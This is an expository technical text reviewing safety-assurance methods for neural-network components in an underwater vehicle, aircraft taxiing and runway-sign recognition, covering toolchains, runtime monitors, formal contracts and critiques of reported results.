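The smallest network performed best, possibly because 24 runs produced too little data for the larger ones. The test data are weak evidence because a random split puts neighbouring moments of the same run into both the training and the test set. The new pipe is a fairer test, but it is only one pipe, on the same flat, empty seabed. *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version of the example in which the water was also clear and the pipe always had the same size and colour. An average heading error of 0.44° therefore shows that the network imitates its teacher well in these conditions, but it does not give the probability of hitting the pipe.

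### Versions and repeatable experiments

The toolchain stores every version of every model in a database, much as programmers do with source code. Each version has a hash, a short string computed from its content. Simulation data and trained networks are too large for the database, so the toolchain puts them on a separate file server and stores only their address and hash in the model. If someone alters a file, its hash no longer matches the recorded one.

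Each time an engineer runs a model, the toolchain saves a metadata file that contains all the settings and references to the inputs. For a training run, these references cover every data file. If the training continued from an earlier network, the file also includes that network's metadata. An engineer can trace the 0.44° result back to the exact network that produced it, then to the 24 runs that supplied its training data, and finally to the pipe shapes in those runs. European aviation guidance calls for tracing a network back to its raw data in this way, and here engineers can do it without extra work.

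Engineers can use the same records to repeat an experiment. A retrained copy still needs new tests because its weights may differ slightly. Training usually involves random numbers, and parallel processors can round differently.

At first, engineers had to start each step by hand and pass its results to the next one. In *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* (2020), Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues added a language for chaining the steps together. In one example, the toolchain trained a network 12 times, once for each combination of three training algorithms and four training lengths, and compared the results. An engineer needed less than an hour to set this up. The vehicle in this version had two networks. One labelled each pixel of a sonar image as pipeline, seafloor or obstacle, and the other learned to steer by trial and reward.

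A larger workflow searched for test scenarios in which the vehicle performed badly, added them to the training data and repeated the process. This improves a network efficiently, but a scenario used for training is no longer an independent test, so the safety case needs results from new scenarios. The metadata at least make it easy to find scenarios that appear in both the training and test data.

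### The safety case and its links

The safety case for the vehicle is written in GSN and has about 100 elements. Its main goal is that the vehicle never collides with the pipeline. The vehicle should also keep the pipe in view and maintain a minimum speed. A simplified version of the case has two supporting goals: that the network outputs a safe heading, and that the engineers have identified and mitigated dangerous behaviours.

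The toolchain extends GSN with links to the other models. For example, the evidence for the network's heading is a statistical analysis of test data. The GSN element for this evidence links to the network's block in the architecture diagram and to the stored simulation results, so a reviewer can open both from the argument.

These links guarantee that the evidence exists, that it belongs to a particular version of the network, and that engineers can repeat the experiment that produced it. Like all traceability links, they do not show whether the evidence is sufficient or the argument sound. The main goal covers all times and conditions, but the published tests took place in a simulator with a flat seabed. The links would work correctly even if nobody had tested the vehicle in murky water or with a pipe of another colour.

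Hartsell and colleagues consider test data generally insufficient for a safety-critical system, so they included tools for reachability analysis, which calculates all the outputs a network can produce for a given range of inputs. If none of these outputs is dangerous, the network is safe for that range. In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues combined an underwater vehicle's steering network with a model of the vehicle's motion and proved that the vehicle would not hit an obstacle within one control step. They also proved, in about ten minutes, that VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, is robust against a very small disturbance (a noise pattern scaled by at most 2 × 10⁻⁸). Both proofs are exact, but the first covers only one control step, which is a tiny part of a pipeline inspection.

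### Estimating trust in the current input

Tests and proofs don't cover situations nobody anticipated, so the toolchain can train an assurance monitor, which runs alongside a network and estimates how closely each new input resembles the training data. If the resemblance is poor, the vehicle can slow down or switch to a simpler controller.

The monitors use inductive conformal prediction, a statistical method that Karsai describes in *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*. Engineers first set aside part of the training data as a calibration set. They then choose a nonconformity score, a number that is higher for inputs less like the training data. One option is to train a second network to compress images and reconstruct them. It reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score.

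Suppose ten calibration images have the scores 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11 and 15. The p-value of a new image is the share of calibration images that score at least as high:

- A new image with a score of 6 has a p-value of 5/10 = 0.5, so it is quite ordinary.
- A score of 14 gives 1/10 = 0.1, which is unusual.
- A score of 20 gives 0, because the image is stranger than all ten.

A real calibration set has to be much larger, since ten images cannot distinguish a one-in-ten event from a one-in-a-thousand event.

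If the new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set, their p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. An alarm at every p-value below 0.05 would then go off for about 5% of perfectly ordinary images. With 20 images a second, that is one false alarm a second. The monitors therefore combine several p-values into one number:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε · pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

For example, with ε fixed at 0.5, a p-value of 0.25 contributes a factor of 1, a p-value of 0.01 contributes 5, and a p-value of 0.81 contributes about 0.56. One strange image has little effect, but three in a row with p-values of 0.01 multiply to 125, while ordinary images mostly reduce the product. The integral averages over all values of ε, so engineers do not have to choose one. The monitor raises an alarm when M, or a running total based on it, passes a threshold.

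The calculation assumes that inputs are independent, but successive camera images are not. One version of the monitor avoids this by generating several slightly different copies of the current image and testing those. Another uses a short window of recent images. Its p-values are no longer evenly distributed, as the theory requires them to be, but unfamiliar inputs should still produce low ones.

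An alarm may mean that something new has appeared, but Karsai notes that it may also come from a rare but legitimate example, or from training examples that were not independent. Like the shuttle's monitor, this one may give no alarm when the network misreads a familiar scene.

In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos reports tests on other systems. In a driving simulator, black lines placed to mislead a steering network caused traffic violations in 105 runs, and the monitor detected all 105. A set of airport photographs from Boeing was harder for the monitor, which had trained on aircraft and ground vehicles and had to recognise people as unknown. It reached an area under the curve of about 0.85, meaning it rated a random unknown image as stranger than a random known one about 85% of the time. Koutsoukos also shows the underwater vehicle avoiding an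 obstacle and losing the pipeline, but gives no error rates for it.

### Detecting a weak thruster

The most detailed underwater results concern a different task, diagnosing thruster faults. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) simulates the BlueROV2, a small vehicle with six thrusters. Seaweed or a broken blade can weaken a thruster and push the vehicle off course. Once a second, a small network reads the six thruster commands, the six measured speeds and the commanded change of heading, and chooses one of 22 classes. One class means that all thrusters are healthy, one means that a vertical thruster is faulty, and the other 20 each pair one of the four horizontal thrusters with one of five levels of damage.

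If a horizontal thruster has 50% to 90% of its normal efficiency, the software reduces the paired thruster's output to match. Below 50%, it switches off both. The vehicle is then slower but can usually still steer.

The training data came from 349 simulated runs of 300 seconds each. After Stojcsics and colleagues discarded the first 20 seconds of each run, about 98,000 data points remained. They used 80% for training and 20% for calibration, and the network classified 92.6% of the calibration data correctly.

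The monitor for this network calculates a p-value for every class and derives two measures from these values. *Credibility* is the p-value of the class the network chose. *Confidence* is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes. If the chosen class has a p-value of 0.62 and the next best has 0.05, credibility is 0.62 and confidence is 0.95. If the next best has 0.55, confidence falls to 0.45, because two classes fit the input almost equally well.

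A further component, the assurance evaluator, accepts the network's output if

0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence > −0.1.

The minus sign before the confidence term is odd. The clear example above scores 0.27 and the ambiguous one 0.42, so the ambiguous result passes more easily, although the paper describes high credibility with high confidence as the preferred case. An automatic search on eight test sequences set the weights, which may partly reflect peculiarities of those sequences. When confidence is close to 1, the rule amounts to rejecting outputs with credibility below about 0.22. After a rejection, the software makes no adjustment and treats the thrusters as healthy, so a real fault goes unaddressed until the evaluator accepts a later output.

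Stojcsics and colleagues tested the system on 60 missions with sharper turns than in the training data. On its own, the network was correct 84.05% of the time. They report that recall rose from 84.05% to 98.37% with the monitor and evaluator, but these two percentages apparently measure different things. The published figures agree with each other if 98.37% is the share of the network's *correct* outputs that the evaluator accepted. On that reading, 1,000 outputs divide as follows:

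| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Network correct | 827 | 14 |
| Network wrong | 48 | 112 |

Around 5.5% of the accepted outputs were still wrong, compared with 16% of all outputs. This is a substantial improvement, but smaller than one would expect from the two recall figures. A simpler filter, which accepted only outputs that the network itself scored at 0.99 or higher, rejected 81% of all outputs.

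Adjusting the thrusters reduced the number of missions the vehicle failed to finish from 27 of 60 to 6. All 6 involved a severe fault in a rear thruster. (One sentence in the paper assigns these 6 failures to the missions without fault detection, but the tables contradict it.) The system took 2.4 seconds on average to react. The adjustments also reduced the vehicle's average distance from its planned path from 5.75 metres to about 2 metres across all 20 types of fault. The paper gives the reduced distance as 1.63 metres in one place and 1.69 in another, but 1.63 matches the average only if one leaves out the two types of fault with which the vehicle never finished.

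These runs all took place in a simulator, which also produced the training data. All 60 missions included a fault, so they show little about how often a false alarm would slow a healthy vehicle. Stojcsics and colleagues planned to move the software to a real BlueROV2.

The vehicle also has a monitor for the network that processes its sonar images. When the images become less familiar, the vehicle slows to its minimum speed. If they become even less familiar, it stops updating its estimate of the pipe's position until the monitor's reading returns to normal.

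### Shortcomings and later tools

Hartsell and colleagues concluded that the toolchain shortened design cycles, tracked data automatically and helped engineers who were not machine-learning specialists. They did not compare teams working with and without it. The short set-up times in the 2020 paper are encouraging, but one is for an experienced user and none is for a newcomer.

The group reported that campaigns could vary individual settings but were poorly suited to describing complex scenarios, so it began to add a scenario language. Workflows could not contain other workflows, and engineers had to rebuild the same loop for each new example. To find a mistake in a workflow, they had to know the toolchain's internal code, and after an error the computers could sit idle for hours or days until someone noticed. Karsai's later slides list branching and parallel loops among the features, so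 the group fixed some of these limits.

The most serious gap for safety was that engineers still had to maintain the safety case by hand. After each retraining, they had to find the affected claims and attach the new results. Karsai's *Tools for Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes one aim of the project as formalising the safety case so that a program can re-evaluate it as conditions change.

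The group's next tools addressed part of this problem. Karsai (2024), in *Developing and Maintaining the Assurance of Software with Open-Source Components*, presents a GSN editor for the code editor Visual Studio Code. It stores the argument as text files that developers can keep alongside their code. A separate database records which models, code, test results and claims depend on each other. If engineers give the underwater vehicle a new sonar, they can follow the dependencies from the sonar to the tests and claims marked for review. They then review these items and clear the marks. Meijer, Mahadevan and colleagues, in *Towards the Co-evolution of Models, Code, and Assurance Cases*, call the combined framework CAID.

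The original toolchain remains available. Vanderbilt University (2023) published a release in March 2023 that includes the BlueROV2 software as a worked example, and registered users can start the toolchain from a research portal. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), a paper from outside the group, includes a BlueROV2 assurance case from 2021 in its dataset.

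## Aircraft taxiing: contracts and a monitor around a steering network

The DARPA programme behind the Vanderbilt toolchain also funded a demonstration of aircraft taxiing. Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, worked on it with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, using Boeing's experimental Deep Taxi platform. Boeing's network, TaxiNet, receives images from a camera on the right wing. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline (the offset, or cross-track error) and the angle between its nose and the centreline (the heading error). A conventional controller converts these two estimates into a steering command.

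The Vanderbilt monitors estimate whether an image resembles the training data. Most of the Collins monitors measure the aircraft's position without using the network.

### An untrusted network

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) starts from the rule in DO-178C that software must do what its requirements state and nothing else. Developers cannot yet show this for a network, so the Collins team accepted that the network might behave unexpectedly and designed the rest of the system so that this would not endanger the aircraft.

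The design follows ASTM F3269-17, a 2017 standard for unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions", which developers cannot fully verify. A monitor checks the complex function or the aircraft and switches control to a simpler, verified fallback when either risks violating a limit. ASTM lists four parts in the 2021 edition: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. According to Cofer, the standard is meant to persuade the FAA that approved monitors are enough, so that developers can change the complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle, which would suit a network that engineers retrain often.

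In the taxiing system, the network is the complex function. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's offset with conventional algorithms, and a fourth checks the network's input.

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity measured by GPS | First choice |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by its edges and pattern | When GPS is unavailable or has the larger error |
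| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the others is available |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To help the aircraft recover after slowing or stopping |

A monitor selector continually picks the position estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager compares this estimate with the edges of the taxiway, predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked, and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The slow command shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. It exists because two requirements conflict: the aircraft must stay on the pavement, but it should also avoid stopping on a runway unnecessarily.

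### One model for design, proof and argument

The team described all these parts and their connections in AADL, an architecture language for embedded systems. Tools can extend AADL through annexes, which attach extra statements to a component. Most of the assurance work here uses two such extensions.

AGREE adds contracts, which engineers write as logical formulas that hold at every time step. It translates them for an automatic solver, which searches for a sequence of values in which every component satisfies its contract but the system violates its requirement. If the solver finds one, AGREE shows it to the engineer as a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the requirement follows from the contracts.

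Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) explain the underlying rule in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. Suppose a system has two parts, M₁ and M₂, and must satisfy a safety property P. If M₁ satisfies P whenever its surroundings satisfy an assumption A, and M₂ satisfies A, then the two together satisfy P. This avoids analysing the whole system at once, which would usually involve far too many states. When components depend on each other, as a controller and an aircraft do, the proof uses induction over time, so that each guarantee at one step rests on guarantees from earlier steps.

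AGREE checks only the contracts, so developers must show separately that each component meets its own. The team synthesized the monitor selector and the contingency manager, using a tool that derives a program from a formal specification and supplies a proof that the program satisfies it. These two components make the decisions, and an error in either could cancel the benefit of all the monitors. The proofs do not cover the monitors, whose algorithms Cofer describes as "verified (or verifiable)".

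Resolute, the other extension, builds the assurance case. Engineers write general rules, such as "an untrusted component is acceptable if a verified monitor can override it", and Resolute applies them to the AADL model. If someone deletes the connection between the contingency manager and the vehicle's controls, the corresponding claim fails the next time Resolute runs. The Vanderbilt engineers, by contrast, had to maintain their safety case by hand. The argument for the taxiing system is based on the override architecture, the diversity of the monitors, the proofs for the selector and manager, and the rules for stopping. The team could also export this argument to AdvoCATE, an assurance-case editor from NASA and its contractor SGT.

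### A contract with numbers

The published slides do not give the contracts in full, but a small example shows how such a proof works. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives Boeing's safety limit as 8 metres either side of the centreline. The other numbers in the example are invented.

- *Speed controller:* the aircraft moves at no more than 5 m/s.
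- *Steering limiter:* the aircraft never points more than 30° away from the centreline.
- *Selected monitor:* the estimated offset is within 0.5 metres of the true one.
- *Contingency manager:* the brakes act no later than 0.4 seconds after the estimate reaches 4 metres.
- *Brakes:* the aircraft slows by at least 2.5 m/s every second.
- *Network:* no guarantee at all.

In the worst case, the aircraft moves sideways at 5 × sin 30° = 2.5 m/s. It covers 1 metre sideways during the delay. Its braking distance is 5² / (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres, of which half, 2.5 metres, is sideways. The largest possible offset is therefore

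4 (threshold) + 0.5 (monitor error) + 1 (delay) + 2.5 (braking) = 8 metres.

The requirement barely holds. With a threshold of 4.5 metres, AGREE would return a counterexample in which the aircraft stops 8.5 metres from the line.

In this example, the slow command brings the aircraft down to 2 m/s, which reduces its total sideways movement during the delay and braking from 3.5 metres to 0.8. The same threshold then allows a monitor error of 3.2 metres, so the aircraft can keep rolling with a poor position estimate that would otherwise force it to stop.

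The conclusion holds for any network, even one that outputs random numbers, because none of the premises is about the network's behaviour. This requires the steering limiter to be independent of the network. The conclusion depends most on the monitor's accuracy. If the monitor's error is 1.5 metres instead of 0.5, the aircraft can end up 9 metres from the centreline even though every other component satisfies its contract.

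An error of that size builds up easily. A constant error of 0.05 m/s in the GPS velocity adds up to 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 1.5 metres after 30. For the inertial monitor, a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² also produces 0.5 metres after 10 seconds, but 4.5 metres after 30, because the position error grows with the square of time. The contract must therefore also limit the time since a better source last corrected the estimate.

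### Two badly trained networks

To test the architecture, the team deliberately trained two networks poorly. One saw only morning images in training and then had to steer at 16:00. Cofer shows this case without the monitors and then with them, when they intervene to keep the aircraft safe. The other network saw only afternoon images in training and had to steer at 12:00. The contingency manager again intervened, slowing or stopping the aircraft based on its predicted offset.

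These cases show that the parts work together and that the monitors can catch at least one realistic kind of defect, but they don't measure reliability. Cofer doesn't report how often the monitors failed to act in time or how often they stopped an aircraft that was in no danger. Even if one treats the two interventions as independent random trials, two successes out of two are consistent with a failure rate as high as 78% at 95% confidence. The rate of unnecessary stops matters just as much, since avoiding them was one of the two requirements. To measure it, the team would have had to run a well-trained network for a long time and count the interventions.

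The wider programme also tested its tools on a small aircraft. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), teams from Collins, the University of California, Berkeley, and SGT worked with Boeing on the tests. The aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and steered around it. When the camera image was noisy or obscured, it stopped until it could safely continue. DARPA does not report how many runs were made, and says the technologies needed further work before real use.

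### Who checks the monitors?

The main objection is that the proof moves the risk from the network to the monitors' own sensing. Cofer raises a form of this objection, asking whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. The monitor is a weak safeguard unless a conventional program can find the centreline reliably, and in that case the aircraft may not need a network.

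A monitor can be much less accurate than the component it checks. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement for the network was to track the centreline to within 1.5 metres, whereas the edge of the taxiway is 8 metres from it. A GPS estimate too coarse for smooth steering may therefore still be good enough to trigger the brakes. Engineers also have established methods for verifying GPS receivers and inertial sensors, which fail for different reasons than a camera does.

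The three monitors are not fully independent, however. The vision monitor's estimate resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. If the vision monitor wrongly identifies a crack or the pavement edge as the centreline, the error can spread to all three. Glare or worn paint could also cause errors in the vision monitor and the network at the same time. The selector relies on each monitor's own measure of confidence, so it will choose a wrong estimate if that estimate has the highest confidence. The synthesised code will then use the wrong position while correctly following its specification.

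Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway, but an aircraft that stops on an active runway may be in the path of another that is landing.

### What the network would have to guarantee

The Collins contracts ask nothing of the network. Researchers from NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon and Boeing later approached the same system from the other side, and calculated which errors the network could make without endangering an aircraft that had no independent monitors. Păsăreanu and colleagues split the system into the controller and the aircraft's motion, which they could model, and the camera and network, which they could not. They then proceeded as follows:

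1. They divided the offset into three bands (left, centre and right) and the heading into three more, and described the controller and the aircraft as a model with 99 states.
2. They let the network's estimate take any value at any step, however wrong.
3. They marked as errors all states in which the aircraft was more than 8 metres from the line or turned by more than 35°, and traced these errors back to the estimates that caused them.
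4. They removed those estimates. What remained was the "weakest assumption", which permits every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe and forbids all others.

The resulting conditions allow the network to give many wrong answers. Suppose the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 metres to the right of the line and also points clearly to the right. The network is allowed to report both correctly, but also to report that the aircraft is near the centre and points right, or that it is on the right and points straight ahead. In all three cases the controller correctly turns left. Boeing used such conditions to help write requirements for the network, which are otherwise hard to obtain. They also give testers a fairer standard than the exact position, because a test fails only if the error would matter.

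The weakest assumption refers to the aircraft's true position, which the system may not know at run time and uses the network to estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore generated a stricter version, with seven states, that refers only to the network's successive estimates and can serve as a monitor. When they divided the offset into 101 bands instead of three, the model grew to 92,709 states and the monitor to 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

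The monitor seems to avoid the objection about sensing because it relies on the motion model instead of sensors. Its seven states match the seven safe combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. In effect, the monitor starts from a known position and calculates where each steering command should have taken the aircraft. A wet surface or a gust of wind could make the real aircraft move differently, and the monitor would not detect it.

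### How often the network errs

To estimate how often such a monitor would intervene, one needs the network's error rates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, measured them on 11,108 images from Boeing. They counted how often the network assigned each true position and heading to each band, a table known as a confusion matrix. For the heading, it gives these shares:

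| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Overall, the network chose the correct heading band for 70% of the images and the correct offset band, out of five, for 62%. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain why the network does better when the aircraft points left. The network placed the aircraft on the wrong side of the centreline in 8 of 7,024 off-centre images and read 211 right-pointing images as left-pointing. The researchers' claim that it makes no "blatant" errors, such as confusing the two sides of the centreline, is therefore nearly true of the offset but not of the heading.

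They replaced the camera and network with these probabilities and analysed the complete system using PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of reaching a given state. In the paper on assumptions, they applied the same method to the seven-state monitor. The analysis showed that the monitored system never breaks the two safety limits in the model. But as the journey gets longer, the probability that the monitor aborts approaches 1, though more slowly when the network is more accurate.

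According to the published probabilities, an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead has about an 8% chance of an abort within two steps. It has a 29% chance of receiving an estimate that makes it turn right. It is then to the right of the line and must turn left, but 26% of the time the next estimate leads to a different command and the monitor aborts. The rarer mirror image of this sequence accounts for the rest of the 8%. The model is coarse because the aircraft moves across a whole band in one step, so a real aircraft would have more time to correct itself. Still, a monitor that is provably safe in the model could stop the aircraft too often to be useful in practice.

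The researchers also tried a guard inside the network. They extracted rules that link certain patterns of neuron outputs to errors of more than 1 metre or 5°. If an image triggers a rule, the system rejects it and takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. The network's headings were correct for 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images. The calculated risk of leaving the taxiway also fell. The calculated probability of aborting was very small, but only because the model treats the images as independent, which makes the probability of ten rejections in a row about 3 in 100 million. In fog, the second image will probably be rejected for the same reason as the first.

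All these probabilities also depend on the assumption that future images will resemble the 11,108 in the dataset. This assumption failed for the Collins team's badly trained networks. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes it a little by dividing Boeing's images into bright and dark and calculating error rates for each group. The analysis can then follow an aircraft through 20 steps in either condition, and through changes from one to the other. It still needs images of every condition the aircraft will meet.

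### The public version of the network

Many researchers have no access to Boeing's network and use a smaller one that Stanford published, also called TaxiNet. Its training images come from a Cessna on one runway in the X-Plane flight simulator, so results for it don't carry over directly to Boeing's. *SAVER* (2024) tests the smaller network with random noise in every pixel. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline with a heading error of 10° and taxis 100 metres at 5 m/s. It is required to finish within 1 metre of the centreline with at least 90% probability, but it does not meet this target. The method needs only 381 simulated runs to estimate the probability to within ten percentage points with 99.9% confidence.

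The most ambitious use of the Stanford network is a report for the FAA. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, imagine an aircraft that aligns itself with the runway after touchdown. They assign this function to DAL A, the strictest level, whereas EASA will at first accept no networks at DAL A or B. The report includes the network's errors under different lighting, as the combined mean squared error of its two outputs:

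| Training images | Tested on morning | Tested on afternoon | Tested on night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon only | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 15.7 |

A network trained only on morning data performs about twice as badly in the afternoon as in the morning, and about 45 times as badly at night. If Boeing's network behaves similarly, the Collins team chose a fairly mild defect for its demonstration.

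Paul and colleagues modelled the aircraft with three channels, each with its own camera, network and filter that rejects unusual images. They then argued that the requirements capture what people want, that the component meets them, and that anything else it does has no unacceptable effect. The last argument relies partly on the rest of the aircraft, because a network can still misread a normal image. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This catches errors that differ between channels. If the three networks are identical, a dark runway could mislead them in the same way, and they would agree on a wrong position.

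Developers would have to supply the evidence for the claims in these arguments. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, is less optimistic about systems of this kind. He expects small networks with a few numerical inputs to reach even DAL A, but currently considers image-based networks too complex for the highest levels.

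## A runway-sign reader with two different networks

The Runway Sign Classifier uses two networks with different designs, training images and programmers, and blocks their output when they disagree. Konstantin Dmitriev and Florian Holzapfel of the Technical University of Munich developed it as a case study with Johann Schumann, a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center. A one-network version for design assurance level D appeared in 2022, and the two-network version, for level C, followed in 2023.

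### Three uses of one network

The system searches images from a forward-facing camera for the signs beside runways and taxiways. Red signs carry mandatory instructions and yellow ones give information. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe three uses for the system, each with its own level, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*.

| Use | What the system does | Role of the pilot | DAL |
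|---|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Reads each sign aloud | Watches for signs and controls the aircraft | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns of signs such as "do not enter", then brakes if the pilot does not react | Can override the warning and the brakes | C |
| Autonomy | Supplies signs and location to the computer that steers the aircraft | None | B or A, depending on the aircraft |

The network receives a 128 × 128 pixel image, draws a box around each sign and labels the sign as mandatory or informational. Conventional text-recognition software then reads the words. The case study covers only the network.

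### Images in place of requirements

Under DO-178C, developers write high-level requirements for what the software must do, refine them into low-level requirements, and write code from those. Nobody can write low-level requirements for a network's weights. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev et al., 2022) describes a process that uses the training images and a short list of textual requirements as the high-level requirements. The trained network takes the place of the low-level requirements and the software architecture.

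Reviewers can therefore check the images as they would check requirements, for accuracy, consistency and agreement with the text. This check is useful because the team found badly placed boxes among its labels. But an image is only one example, while a requirement applies to every case it describes, so even five hundred correct labels do not determine what the network should do with a new image.

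For the first version, a script moved a virtual camera around four airports in the FlightGear flight simulator and labelled the signs automatically. The team kept 500 images and used 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. It also labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network's average precision on the simulated and real test images together was above 99%, and the requirement was 95%.

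The paper defines this measure, usually called recall, as the number of correctly detected signs divided by the number of signs present. False detections do not lower it, but the team also tested images of lettering that was not a sign. There are too few real images to confirm the requirement on their own. By the formula used for inspecting medical devices, testers must detect 59 signs without a miss to show a 95% detection rate with 95% confidence. The team also examined failures on the test images and enlarged the training set until the result was good enough, so the test was no longer fully independent. Dmitriev and colleagues describe the real-image test as a demonstration of the concept and say they chose the numbers in the system requirements arbitrarily.

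### Linking each image to a requirement

The 2023 version adds explicit requirements for the data. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, list the conditions that the images must cover:

- *Airport:* San Francisco, Boston or San Diego
- *Weather:* fair, rain, snow or fog
- *Time of day:* morning, afternoon, dusk or dawn
- *Distance from the sign:* 10 to 16 metres, in three bands
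- *Camera height:* 1.0 to 1.9 metres, in three bands
- *Sideways offset from the sign:* 0 to 2 metres, in three bands

Engineers tag each image with its conditions. The program DataTrace extends SimPol, a traceability tool for model-based design. It fetches the textual requirements from the team's database and stores links between them and the tagged images. An image of a snowy Boston taxiway at dusk, for example, would have links to the requirements for Boston, snow and dusk, and to one band each for distance, height and offset.

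DataTrace shows the links as a matrix, from which reviewers check a sample, and as a chart of how well the images cover each requirement. A missing condition would appear as a gap in the chart. The links can also expose images that fall outside the requirements. The first dataset included Anchorage, which is not on the 2023 list, so any remaining Anchorage image would have no airport requirement to link to.

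The six lists allow 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, so 500 images can cover at most 39% of them. A chart that counts each condition separately could look complete even if no image showed Boston in snow at dusk.

Distance is a more serious problem. The system requirements, which the team carried over from the first version, call for recognising signs up to 75 metres away, but the data requirements stop at 16 metres. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) assumes a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 m/s) and braking at 6 m/s² for a related braking system. The aircraft needs 20 metres to stop at that rate, so detecting a sign at 16 metres is too late to stop before reaching it. DataTrace cannot detect the mismatch because it compares images with the data requirements and does not compare the two sets of requirements. An engineering model that stored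 both distances as numbers could compare them automatically.

### Two networks and a monitor

The first network, YOLOv2, has a 19-layer backbone and finds and labels signs in a single pass. The second, Faster R-CNN, has a 50-layer backbone and first proposes regions that may contain a sign, then classifies them. The team wrote eight requirements to keep the two networks different and to compare their outputs.

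| Requirement | Content | What the team reports |
|---|---|---|
| RSC-A1 | Two dissimilar networks detect signs independently | Done |
| RSC-A2 | A monitor compares their outputs and blocks them if they differ too much | Done |
| RSC-A3 | Different network architectures | Done |
| RSC-A4 | Independent datasets for training and testing | Done: images from FlightGear and from another simulator, X-Plane, in separate repositories |
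| RSC-A5 | Different programming languages | Done: MATLAB and Python |
| RSC-A6 | Different electronic hardware | No implementation reported |
| RSC-A7 | Different people build the networks | Done |
| RSC-A8 | Different people or groups verify the networks | No separate verifiers reported |

The monitor forwards the first network's output if both networks give the same label and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. It measures the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

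Suppose both networks draw a box 40 pixels wide and 15 high, with an area of 600 pixels. The second box lies 10 pixels further right and 4 lower. The boxes share 30 × 11 = 330 pixels and together cover 600 + 600 − 330 = 870, so the IoU is 330 / 870 = 0.38. This is above the monitor's threshold of 0.32, so the monitor accepts the output. If the second box moved another 2 pixels right and 1 down, the IoU would fall to 280 / 920 = 0.30 and the monitor would block the output.

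Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, based on how far the boxes overlapped on the FlightGear test images. They did not derive it from a hazard rate, which would have required knowing how often two wrong outputs agree, and they don't report that figure. The threshold can also block correct outputs. The first version counted a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true box by more than 50%, but two boxes that barely pass this test can have an IoU of about 0.2 with each other if they err in opposite directions.

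The paper reports a mean IoU of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, which cannot both be correct. For values between 0 and 1 with mean μ, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(μ(1 − μ)), which is √(0.66 × 0.34) ≈ 0.47 here. It would reach that maximum only if every pair of boxes either matched perfectly or did not overlap at all. A standard deviation of about 0.2 would fit both the mean and the threshold.

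Faster R-CNN achieved an average precision of 100% on simulated images. The paper does not give the number of images, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the miss rate. It reports no test of the two-network system on real images.

### When one network misses the sign

The monitor works like a unanimous vote. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) gives the example of an image with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, but only one finds the bicycle. A unanimous vote reports only the person, while a rule that accepts anything found by at least one detector also reports the bicycle. Neither detector finds the dog, so no voting rule can report it.

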